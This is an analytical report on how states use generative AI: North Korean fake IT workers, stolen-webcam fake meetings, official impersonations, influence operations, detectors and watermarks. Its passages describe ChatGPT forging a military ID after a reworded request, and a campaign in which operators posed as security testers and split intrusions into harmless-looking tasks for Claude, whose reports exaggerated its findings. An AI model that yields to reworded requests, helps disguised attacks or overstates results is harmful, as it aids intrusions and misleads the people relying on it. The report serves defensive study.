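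Okta, a company that sells login software, concluded that even jobs that last only a few weeks can be worthwhile for North Korea if AI tools automate the applications. Its researchers saw workers use chatbots to learn programming languages they needed for a job, and small teams of helpers use AI to schedule interviews for many personas, according to The Record's *North Korean IT workers seen using AI tools to scam firms*.

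Some workers also steal data or threaten to publish it unless the employer pays. At KnowBe4, a security training company, a North Korean hire tried to load malware onto the company laptop, but the company quickly stopped the attempt, according to ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up*. An AI developer that hired such a worker would have someone on its staff working for a state.

Estimates of the total revenue vary widely:

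- Greenbot's *FBI seizes $7.74M in crypto tied to North Korean weapons program* cites a United Nations estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year.
- Hyde (2026), in *FBI: North Korean IT Workers Infiltrating Western Workforces*, attributes a figure of nearly $800 million for 2024 to the US Treasury.
- Biometric Update's *Deepfakes contributing to North Korea’s war chest, global intelligence ops* gives a total of perhaps $1 billion over the life of the scheme and credits the FBI.

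None of these accounts explains how the number was calculated. Biometric Update also quotes a KnowBe4 expert who thinks there are between 1,000 and 10,000 such workers, which allows a rough check. The Treasury's figure would work out to $800,000 per worker at the low end of that range, which is hard to believe, and $80,000 at the high end, an ordinary salary for a programmer. The figure is therefore plausible only if the workforce is near the top of the range, many workers hold several jobs, or the total includes a lot of money from extortion.

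### Edited photographs are common, live swaps less so

Reports on the scheme often mention deepfakes without saying what kind, but the most common kind is a still picture. Microsoft's March 2026 report *AI as tradecraft* says a North Korean group it calls Jasper Sleet used an app named Faceswap to put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents. The group sometimes reused one AI-generated photograph for several personas, according to CyberScoop. The altered faces in these findings are in documents and on CVs, not in live video. Microsoft also found that Jasper Sleet and two other North Korean groups used voice-changing software to disguise their accents in remote interviews, according to ITPro's *Is your new hire an AI clone?*

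There is less evidence of live face swaps, but it is real. A Polish AI company interviewed two candidates with fake faces and suspected that the same person was behind both, partly because the second was more confident answering questions the first had already heard. Unit 42 found that details of the case matched known North Korean methods, which is reasonable evidence of a North Korean link but does not identify the person. The Slovak security company ESET has also seen North Korean workers swap faces in real time. In September 2026, agencies from the United States, Japan, Australia and Germany reported that WaterPlum, a North Korean hacking group that shares infrastructure with the IT workers, had used face-swapping tools in video interviews. WaterPlum's operators pose as recruiters, so the fake face in these interviews may be the interviewer's.

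A live face swap lets one worker apply for the same job several times with different faces, and it lets a worker whose picture is on an FBI wanted poster appear on camera. But many workers seem to avoid the camera altogether, which they would have little reason to do if they had a dependable face swap. According to VOA, the July alert lists refusal of a video interview as a warning sign, along with a request for payment in cryptocurrency and a bank account in somebody else's name.

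Jeff Lunglhofer, the security chief of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told The Record that the deepfakes used in interviews were not yet good enough to fool attentive interviewers. He has seen many such attempts, but his evidence leaves out any deepfakes that nobody noticed.

### Forged military IDs

North Korean spies have also used generated images to make phishing emails look official. In 2025 the South Korean security company Genians described emails that impersonated a defence institution and contained a forged military identity card. Genians attributed them to Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. Radio Free Asia's *‘This is fake’* reports that North Korean hackers have aimed such deceptions at officials, journalists, researchers and human rights activists.

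Copying a military ID is illegal in South Korea, and Genians found that ChatGPT at first refused to make one but complied after the request was reworded. The forged card only had to persuade an email recipient to open the attached malware. A competent forger could have achieved the same with ordinary image-editing software, so AI saved the hackers some work but did not give them a new kind of attack.

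### Fake meetings with real faces

North Korea's most profitable known use of fake video calls relies mainly on genuine recordings. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (November 2026) described a scheme the FBI calls FaceStealer, which had stolen more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months. The FBI attributes it to the state-sponsored group that Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet, which Microsoft and Google also link to the Axios attack.

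The hackers start with a Telegram or LinkedIn account hijacked from an earlier victim. They read the old chats, message the victim's contacts and propose a meeting. The meeting link leads to a copy of Zoom or Teams on the hackers' server, where the target sees webcam footage of the person they know, often with other participants. The hackers then claim in the chat that nobody can hear the target and send instructions for fixing the sound, which install malware when the target follows them. Meanwhile, the fake site records the target's webcam, which gives the hackers footage of another person to use in the next call.

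A recording cannot answer questions, so the hackers pretend there is a sound problem and move the conversation into text. In other respects a recording is better than a deepfake, because it has no visual errors, needs no graphics card, and shows somebody the target already trusts. The FBI says the hackers have begun to make deepfakes too, which let them impersonate people they have never hacked, such as well-known figures in the cryptocurrency business. But the scheme still relies "overwhelmingly" on stolen footage. The Justice Department (2026), which seized the scheme's cloud servers, nevertheless announced the scheme as a "Super Intelligence-Enabled" campaign, and The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) put deepfake video calls in its headline. Neither description fits the FBI's technical account very well.

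The announcement also covered more than $1.2 billion in seized cryptocurrency, but this came from a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance. The FBI and private companies blame that theft on a different North Korean group, according to *North Korean hackers steal more than $400 million using video images* (Vicens, 2026).

The method is older than the FBI's warning. Financial News' *One Video Interview and They Take Everything* (2026) reports that the Russian security company Kaspersky has traced victims of a very similar campaign back to 2023, in countries from Japan to Sweden. Researchers at another security company, Arctic Wolf, found material on the group's servers that targeted 677 people, according to Biometric Update's *North Korean hackers steal faces for crypto fraud and cyberattacks*.

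### Impersonated American officials

In June 2025 somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The account's display name looked like a State Department email address, but Signal users can choose any display name. At least two of the targets received voicemails with an AI-generated imitation of Rubio's voice. The State Department warned its diplomats in July, and thought the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts.

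A voicemail is easier to fake than a live call, because the impostor can regenerate it until it sounds right and never has to reply. Live video impersonation is rarer. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious because the caller asked oddly political questions, and he ended the call.

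No government has publicly blamed another state for either impersonation. Foreign ministers are natural targets for spies, but the choice of target is weak evidence of state involvement, because a voice clone costs almost nothing and pranksters also call politicians. Ordinary criminals impersonate officials too. In a 2026 announcement, the FBI warned of fraudsters who pose as its staff and use AI-generated videos to cheat people who have already lost money to fraud.

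### How well people and detectors do

People are bad at recognising deepfakes. In 2024 Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies with more than 86,000 participants and found that people judged correctly about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure for video was 57 percent. Voices are no easier to judge; in an experiment published by Barrington and colleagues in 2025, listeners who heard a real voice and its AI clone thought they belonged to the same person about 80 percent of the time.

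Automatic detectors do well on fakes that resemble their training examples and much worse on new ones. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test published in 2025, uses fakes that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, freely available detectors scored 50 percent lower on its videos than on older tests, 48 percent lower on its audio and 45 percent lower on its images. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

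These experiments mostly used recordings. In a live call, an interviewer can ask the candidate to turn sideways or pass a hand over their face, and Unit 42 cites research from New York University in which such requests helped people detect fakes with high accuracy. Unit 42 also expected the weaknesses in the fakes to disappear quickly, so this advantage may not last. In Help Net Security's *How to spot a North Korean fake in a job interview* (2026), a researcher claims only that these tests can expose low-quality fakes, so passing them is weak evidence that a face is real.

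Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when impostors are rare, as with the accounts that distil AI models. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants are impostors, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of honest applicants:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 impostors | 19 | 1 |
| 9,980 honest applicants | 200 | 9,780 |

19 ÷ (19 + 200) = 0.09

Only about 9 percent of the alarms are correct, so an employer that rejected everyone the detector flagged would turn away 200 honest people to stop 19 impostors. The employer could also break the law if the detector made more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others. Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight*, a law firm's guide to the scheme, reminds employers that discrimination law still applies while they look for North Koreans.

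The example also favors the detector because it assumes that every impostor alters their video. If only five of the 20 use a live swap and the rest show their own faces under stolen names, the detector will flag about five impostors and the same 200 honest applicants. In a FaceStealer meeting, it would correctly classify the video as genuine.

A second check on the flagged applicants helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave 18 impostors and four honest applicants flagged, so 82 percent of those still flagged would be impostors. A second test of the image would probably do much worse, because a cheap camera or a bad connection can make an honest applicant fail both tests.

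### Checks that do not depend on the image

The best protection against a fake meeting is to contact the other person through another channel. If the invitation came over Telegram, the FBI suggests confirming by telephone, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen webcam clips of 900+ victims* (2026). The target needs to call a number they already had, since the hackers may control every account the invitation mentions. The FBI also advises people to open the official app themselves and enter the meeting code instead of clicking a link, and to leave the camera off until they have talked with the other person. It warns them never to run a script or paste a command to fix a meeting problem, a rule that would stop the attack even if the target believed the faces on screen were real.

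To check whether a candidate controls the LinkedIn account they claim as theirs, the Security Alliance, a group of cryptocurrency security specialists, recommends asking them to send a connection request. This exposes anyone who has copied a stranger's profile, but not someone who has taken over the stranger's account. Unexpected questions about local landmarks or that day's weather used to be useful, but a candidate who reads answers from ChatGPT can look those up too.

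In-person meetings are harder to fake, and Coinbase now requires some in-person contact before it hires anyone. This check can still fail, because helpers in the United States have lent workers their identities and could attend in the workers' place. It helps if someone who will work with the new employee every day attends, because they would notice a different person on later calls.

Employers detect some impostors only after they start work. Microsoft saw new hires enter their payroll details from internet addresses it already associated with Jasper Sleet. It also saw a rise in "impossible travel" alerts, which appear when one account signs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. The laptop farm hides a worker's location only while they connect through the company's laptop, so one sign-in from another machine can reveal it. Until an employer has seen a few months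 of these records, it can limit new remote staff to the systems their job requires.

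## Generated text, images and video in influence operations

An influence operation is a covert, coordinated effort to change what an audience believes or does. It usually has to reach thousands of people, unlike an impostor on a video call, who has to deceive only one. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 and posted a video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. They also put the message into the news ticker of a live broadcast.

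The Zelensky deepfake failed. The head looked wrong on a body that hardly moved, Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that a faked surrender might be coming, and Zelensky answered with a real video the same day. Pro-Russian accounts spread the fake, but nobody has published proof of who made it. The hackers reached an audience by breaking into a broadcaster, and the text they put on its ticker required no AI. A more convincing video is now easy to make, but its makers would still need a way to reach viewers.

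### What AI does at each stage

The people who run an influence operation choose a message, produce the material, invent outlets and people to publish it, distribute it, and hope that real people share it. Generative AI helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

Humans still choose most of the messages. According to Anthropic, a Russian speaker who ran propaganda through a local radio station in the Central African Republic gave Claude the topics and the pro-Russian, anti-French talking points. Some operators also ask for help with planning. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how, in October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign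 had gone ahead anyway.

AI saves the most labour in producing content. Anthropic found people working for Russian state media who used Claude for sub-editing. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles, and an employee of a state outlet used it to produce screen captions, headlines and voice-over scripts for broadcast. In one case Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings. Anthropic says using Claude gave one person the output of a whole team, but it could not tell how much of the outlets' output passed through Claude.

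Influence operations can use AI to generate a logo, staff photographs and biographies for an invented outlet, but they can also copy existing material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel that published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. Operators in Russia promoted the institute with posts written by ChatGPT, but 34 of the 36 scholarly articles OpenAI checked were stolen from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited one article, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science.

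Anthropic linked one operator "with high confidence" to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and wrote testimony for two people to read at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether they read it. The overview mentions testimony delivered in a live session, but the case study says the company could not confirm that any of it reached its audience.

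To distribute their content, operators need accounts that platforms do not delete. Each account needs a phone number, an internet address that doesn't give the operator away, and some weeks of harmless activity. AI can write the software that manages these accounts, but platforms can still remove them. According to the Chinese user's report, platforms took down almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts in the first few days. Operators can also buy engagement. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, did so as a test and received over 100,000 likes, comments and other reactions from more than 30,000 fake accounts. It found this engagement cheap and easy to get.

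AI contributes least to pick-up by real people. OpenAI came across something close to a natural experiment when an operator connected to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six different accounts posted six of them:

| | Followers of the account | Views of the tweet | Views per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
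| Most-viewed tweet | Over 600,000 | Over 150,000 | About 0.25 |
| Least-viewed tweet | 827 | 57 | 0.07 |

One tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views as the other, but less than four times as many views per follower. Most of the difference came from the larger account's 600,000 followers, an audience that a chatbot can't supply.

### Russia: staged witnesses and a filler machine

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that has targeted Ukraine and Western elections. The French agency VIGINUM counted 77 Storm-1516 efforts between August 2023 and March 2025. A typical one starts with a video in which a supposed witness or whistleblower makes an accusation. The video may use an actor, a deepfake or a real recording with a new voice. A throwaway account posts the video. Obscure websites and paid articles in foreign media then report on it, and pro-Russian influencers share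 those reports as if they were independent journalism.

In late 2023 the operation spread a story that Zelensky's associates had bought him two yachts for $75 million. The evidence was a YouTube video and forged papers, and both yachts were still for sale. DCWeekly, a fake Washington news site connected to John Mark Dougan, the American propagandist in Moscow, ran the story. Members of Congress repeated it while they were debating aid to Ukraine, and Senator Thom Tillis said publicly that colleagues had objected that people would buy yachts with the money. This is one of the clearest cases of an influence operation's story being picked up, and it depended on a forged document and a willing audience. AI played a smaller part, rewriting ordinary news so that DCWeekly looked like a working newspaper.

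The attribution is unusually specific. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organisation, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and said that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had directed and financed its work. According to the Treasury, the money helped pay for at least 100 websites, a server that ran generative AI tools, and part of the rent on the apartment where the server stood. The French agency VIGINUM also named a suspected GRU officer as a coordinator. Neither the US nor France published the underlying intelligence, but their accounts agree.

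Another Russian campaign, Operation Overload, used AI to increase its output. The research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted 230 different pieces of content from it in the year to June 2024 and 587 in the nine months from September 2024, so the monthly rate rose by about 240 percent. They attributed much of the increase to AI tools that anyone can use.

### China: the GoLaxy documents

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he and his colleague Brett Benson found that GoLaxy collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles of individuals and uses generative AI to create fake people suited to each target. When The New York Times asked the company for comment, pages about its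 government relations began to disappear from its website. That suggests the documents are genuine, though Axios could not verify them independently (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

In the data on Taiwan, Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, found 170 detailed files on politicians, about 23 million household registration records and some 5,000 social media accounts marked as targets, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The number of registration records roughly equals Taiwan's population. One project required at least 100 virtual characters that could chat in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English.

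The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) explains that the system, called GoPro, is supposed to follow political news, pick out influential people, write text in various styles and post it through hundreds of automated accounts that staff control from one dashboard. GoLaxy claimed to have picked out about 3,000 important users from 180,000 on Twitter in Hong Kong. But according to the documents, building believable accounts without alerting the platforms is still a bottleneck, and doing so requires separate devices, foreign phone numbers and disguised internet addresses. As with the Rybar tweets, generating text was far easier for the company than getting it seen.

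The evidence that the system was used is much weaker than the evidence that it was designed. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four social media accounts to GoLaxy, two of them because the company's engineers followed or befriended them. Vanderbilt University (2025) says that GoLaxy "apparently" ran campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied giving technical support to activities in either place, according to an essay by Goldstein and Benson in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025).

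Some press accounts also conflate events from different years. Axios reports that GoLaxy built its personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model and allegedly used them before Taiwan's election and against critics of Hong Kong's security law. That model came out a year after the election and more than four years after the law, so any personas used then must have run on something else. Accounts of the American data also differ. Axios mentions profiles of at least 117 members of Congress, The Record says all 117 were Republicans, and The Online Citizen describes a template covering every member of the 117th Congress, which sat until January 2023. The figure may have come from the number of that Congress rather than a count of people.

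GoLaxy's listed clients include China's internet regulator, the Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. If the list is accurate, its work for them was state-backed, though Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls the company. *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), from the American think tank the German Marshall Fund, describes GoLaxy as one of many Chinese firms that sell services for monitoring and steering public opinion, mostly for use inside China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes what looks like another such firm, a private company that probably worked for provincial governments. Its staff posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills.

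### Iran and Israel: propaganda in wartime

During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most-viewed fake videos, supposedly showing the results of Iranian strikes, had together passed 100 million views. That is far more than any covert operation in the AI companies' reports received. But many of the accounts that posted such videos wanted traffic or money, and the view count is not evidence that the Iranian government made them.

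The evidence against Iranian state bodies is better for the period that includes the 2026 war with the United States and Israel. Anthropic removed three accounts that it tied to named propaganda institutions, including one under the Ministry of Culture. The users accessed Claude with foreign phone numbers and disguised connections, but mentioned their employers and roles in conversation and uploaded documents with official branding. These disclosures, along with public sources that confirmed some of the users' positions, are stronger evidence than a cluster of internet addresses.

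A command room in a seminary in Mashhad turned security service bulletins into posts that appeared to come from unconnected people. It used dozens of activists and paid promotion on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. During the war, another of the three operations attributed false claims to RAND and two other American research institutions and wrote messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesman. The operators worked in six languages and planned for 20. But the channels where Anthropic shows the content appearing served Persian speakers inside Iran, so the foreign audience may have been much smaller than the plans suggest.

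Iranians were also the target of an operation that the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described in October 2025 and called PRISONBREAK. More than 50 fake accounts on X urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts dated from 2023 but were mostly inactive until January 2025. On 23 June 2025, while Israeli aircraft were reportedly still bombing Evin prison in Tehran, the network posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison gate. Several news organisations took it for real footage. Other posts called on people to go to the prison and free the inmates.

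The timing is the best clue to who was responsible, because an outsider would have had trouble preparing such a video without knowing about the strike in advance. Still, an operator who worked very fast could have made it after the first reports. The Citizen Lab concluded that the evidence best fit an operation by an Israeli government agency or a contractor under its close supervision, but it did not identify the agency. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, but most drew little response from real users. The prison video spread further because journalists shared it.

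### The United States: a shopping list and an older network

The public evidence on deepfakes and the United States shows what officials wanted to do. In October 2024 The Intercept published a procurement document in which Joint Special Operations Command, which carries out some of the American military's most secret missions, asked for software to create online personas that look like real people but do not exist. It wanted matching photographs, video and sound, including "selfie" videos with convincing backgrounds that social media companies' software would not detect. In a 2025 document, its parent command asked for AI agents that could influence foreign audiences and suppress dissenting arguments. Requests like these don't show that a contractor delivered the tools or that anybody used them.

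The evidence for an older operation is firmer. In August 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory analysed fake accounts that had promoted American views in Central Asia and the Middle East for almost five years. Some of the accounts used AI-generated faces. Meta later linked the accounts on its platforms to people associated with the US military. Only 19 percent of the accounts in the network had more than 1,000 followers, and a typical post got a handful of likes at most.

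### More output, few readers

AI companies now publish regular reports on influence operations. Microsoft counted over 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content in July 2025, more than twice as many as in July 2024. Google reported in February 2026 that operators from Russia, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia used Gemini for research, writing and translation, but had gained no breakthrough capability from it.

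OpenAI and Anthropic describe the reach of influence operations using the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content that stays within one community on one platform) to 6.

| Operation | Output | Known audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons on X | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| French advertising agency, clients unknown | 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement | 2 |
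| International Burke Institute | A website, social media posts and a dozen Telegram channels | Mostly 10,000 to 20,000 followers per channel | Low 3 |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa, many under the name of a "Dr Manuel Godsin" | 53 articles under that name | Readers of real African news sites | Low 4 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | Listeners to an FM station and readers of local outlets | 4 |

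The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether anybody believes it. A high rating may not mean that outsiders picked up the content. The Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company, had created and funded the Central African station, so the operation had its own way to reach listeners from the start.

According to a status report that a Chinese unit wrote to impress its superiors, the unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3 percent, got over 300 shares or comments.

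These reports probably understate what the most capable operators achieve. AI companies often catch an operation before it has built an audience, and they would miss the work the Chinese user described doing on local machines with DeepSeek and Qwen models. But an operation with a large audience would attract attention from platforms and journalists, whichever model wrote its posts.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) is the best study of what changes when a real influence operation adopts AI. It compares articles from one such operation, the site DCWeekly, before and after 20 September 2023, when the site stopped lightly editing other outlets' stories and began to have an OpenAI model rewrite them. Daily output more than doubled and the range of subjects grew. The researchers then showed articles from both periods to 880 American adults, who found the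 later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. The study had no comparable site that did not adopt AI, so other causes may explain part of the growth, and the survey does not show how many people chose to read DCWeekly.

### Why persuasion experiments don't measure a covert campaign

AI models persuade people well in controlled experiments. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with claims from Russian and Iranian covert propaganda. About 24 percent of those who had read nothing agreed, compared with 47 percent of those who had read the original propaganda and 44 percent of those who had read articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

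Conversations with chatbots may persuade people more than articles do. In a study published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Special training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added much less, which casts some doubt on GoLaxy's approach. Models became more persuasive by using more factual claims, and the more persuasive models got more of their facts wrong. In Nature the same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues reported that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points.

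Participants in these experiments agreed to take part, got paid and gave the text or chatbot their attention. In a covert campaign, the operator must first reach somebody:

average shift in the population = share of people reached × average shift among them

An influence campaign can gain more from a larger audience than from more persuasive text. Suppose 100,000 people in a country of 100 million read a campaign's text attentively, and it moves each of them by 10 points, as much as the chatbots did in Canada and Poland. The average shift across the country is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 points. Making the text 51 percent more persuasive raises that to 0.015, while a popular broadcaster who repeats the claim could raise it a hundredfold. The anti-Takaichi videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had at most four views each.

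Influence operations also reach some people far more than others. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans with surveys taken around the 2016 election. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw the most. They found no relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The campaign did not use generative AI, but better writing would not have changed who saw it.

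Private conversations more closely resemble the experiments. Anthropic found that people linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, had used Claude to study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then chat in his name with his contacts in Iran. The contacts apparently did not know that he wasn't writing the messages. No government ran this operation, but one could do the same if it had somebody's trusted account or a persona that strangers wanted to talk to.

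An average over the population also misses operations against individuals, which can succeed without changing anyone's opinion if the target stops posting. The Chinese user described fake obituaries for a living dissident and thousands of abusive complaints meant to get another dissident's account restricted. OpenAI confirmed that false reports of the first man's death had spread and that X had restricted the second man's account, but it did not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction.

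### Real footage dismissed as fake

As people learn more about deepfakes, genuine recordings become easier to dismiss as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". On 2 September 2025, President Trump published footage of an American strike on a boat that he said carried drugs from Venezuela. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that the video was AI-generated and cited an answer from Gemini as evidence. An initial Reuters check found no sign of manipulation. On the same day, Trump dismissed a video of a bag falling from a White House window as probably AI-generated, although his staff had already treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might "have to just blame AI".

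Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such denials work. In five experiments with over 15,000 Americans, they presented real scandals followed by an invented response from the politician. Calling the story fake raised support for the politician when participants had only read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had watched a video. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could generate realistic video by typing a sentence, so the protection that video gave may have weakened since.

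A state may succeed if people stop trying to find out whether a recording is real, even if it convinces no one that the recording is fake. Unreliable detectors, and chatbots that give confident opinions about videos, make people more likely to give up.

### Labels and watermarks

One remedy is to record where a file came from. Under the Content Credentials standard, which Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others support, a camera or AI tool attaches a statement about the file's origin. It also adds a digital signature calculated from the contents, which no longer matches if anyone changes the picture without signing it again. The signature shows which device or program produced the file and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the caption is accurate. A Storm-1516 video of a paid actor could therefore carry a valid signature from the camera that filmed it.

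The statement is also easily lost, because a screenshot removes it and many platforms strip it out when a user uploads a file. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a labelled video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. Viewers therefore cannot tell from a missing label whether a file is real, because most genuine pictures have none either. Labelling authentic footage could in time make it harder to claim falsely that it is fake, but a witness in Tehran may have good reason not to sign a video.

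A watermark is part of the content itself, so it survives some copying. In the best-known design for text, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), software uses each token to divide the vocabulary secretly into two lists, "green" and "red", and nudges the model towards a green token next. With lists of equal size, ordinary text will be about half green. A detector that knows the secret counts the green tokens, g, among all the tokens, T, and calculates

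z = (g − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

A threshold of z = 4 wrongly flags about one human text in 30,000. Suppose that 70 percent of a watermarked text is green:

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media comment | 30 | 21 | 2.2 |
| News article | 400 | 280 | 8.0 |

At this strength, the detector needs at least 100 tokens, so it easily catches the article but misses the comment. If an editor or a second model rewrites the text until only 55 percent of its tokens are green, the detector needs 1,600 tokens. Images and video hold much more data than text, so a watermark in them can be sturdier, but cropping, compression and deliberate attacks still weaken it.

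Watermarks work only if the developer adds them and the operator can't remove them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can switch the watermark off. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, but the rule is unlikely to constrain a police unit that runs its own copy of DeepSeek for covert work. Operators already remove simpler traces. For the Godsin articles, one operator had ChatGPT avoid long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. A Ghanaian site published one article in which somebody had deleted the dashes, leaving the sentences garbled.

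A deepfake can still influence viewers who see and believe a label saying it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing and warned some of them beforehand that the video was fake. The warnings helped, but many participants who believed them still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

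## Evidence of capability and motive

Influence operations have to appear in public to work, so researchers can collect their posts and count their readers. But governments try to hide model theft and preparations to sabotage data centres, so analysts have to judge from indirect evidence what a government could do to an AI developer (its capability) and whether it wants to (its motive).

### How analysts judge what they cannot see

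The best evidence of capability is what a government's hackers have already done. In December 2024 the White House confirmed that Salt Typhoon, a group linked to China, had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies, where it stole call records and listened to the calls of people in politics. Hackers who can do that can probably get into an AI company's email. But the public record contains only the operations that somebody discovered, so it leaves out the best ones. It also makes attackers look skilled when their victims were merely careless. The same group was linked to a July 2025 intrusion at a European telecommunications company, where defenders spotted the intruders before they got further into the network, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

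Malware built for one target, or the use of a software flaw nobody else knows about, suggests that an attacker has money and skill. Simple tools don't show that an attacker lacks them, because a sensible intelligence service saves its best tools for targets that need them.

Figures for staff and budgets are easy to misuse. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said while asking Congress for money in 2023 that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of them worked only on China. He was comparing a whole country's hackers with one American agency's cyber staff, leaving out the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

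Evidence of motive also has weaknesses. Official plans describe goals but rarely methods. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal it could pursue through theft but also through subsidies and good universities. Procurement documents, such as the American request for undetectable fake personas, show what officials want but not necessarily what they obtain. Leaked company files, such as GoLaxy's, mix real work with sales talk.

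The choice of targets is usually the strongest clue to motive, because hackers have limited time and must choose whom to attack. AI agents weaken this clue because they can try thousands of organisations and get into those with exposed passwords. The list of victims then mostly shows which organisations were careless with their passwords.

### The campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a suspected state operation carried out by AI agents. It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. In September 2025 the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

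The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or trying a password. It gave these jobs to several copies of Claude Code and tracked the results. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person took five to 20 minutes to decide what to steal.

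Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but it doesn't say what unit it used to measure that work. Measured by time, the human share in the first example is between 1 and 14 percent. The direction of the campaign was much less automated than the labour, since people decided to attack during those few minutes and had already chosen the targets and built the software.

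Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. Claude's reports were often exaggerated, listing passwords that didn't work and supposed secrets that were public, so the operators had to check them.

Outside security researchers had good reasons to complain about the report. Anthropic names no victims, lists none of the addresses or file signatures that other defenders could use to search for the same hackers, and doesn't explain how it identified the group. Shortly after publication, it corrected a statement that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Some critics also raised a weaker objection, asking why Chinese spies would use an American service whose owner could watch them. The Russian-linked group that stole drone software took the same risk, and Chinese spies may have wanted the best model they could get.

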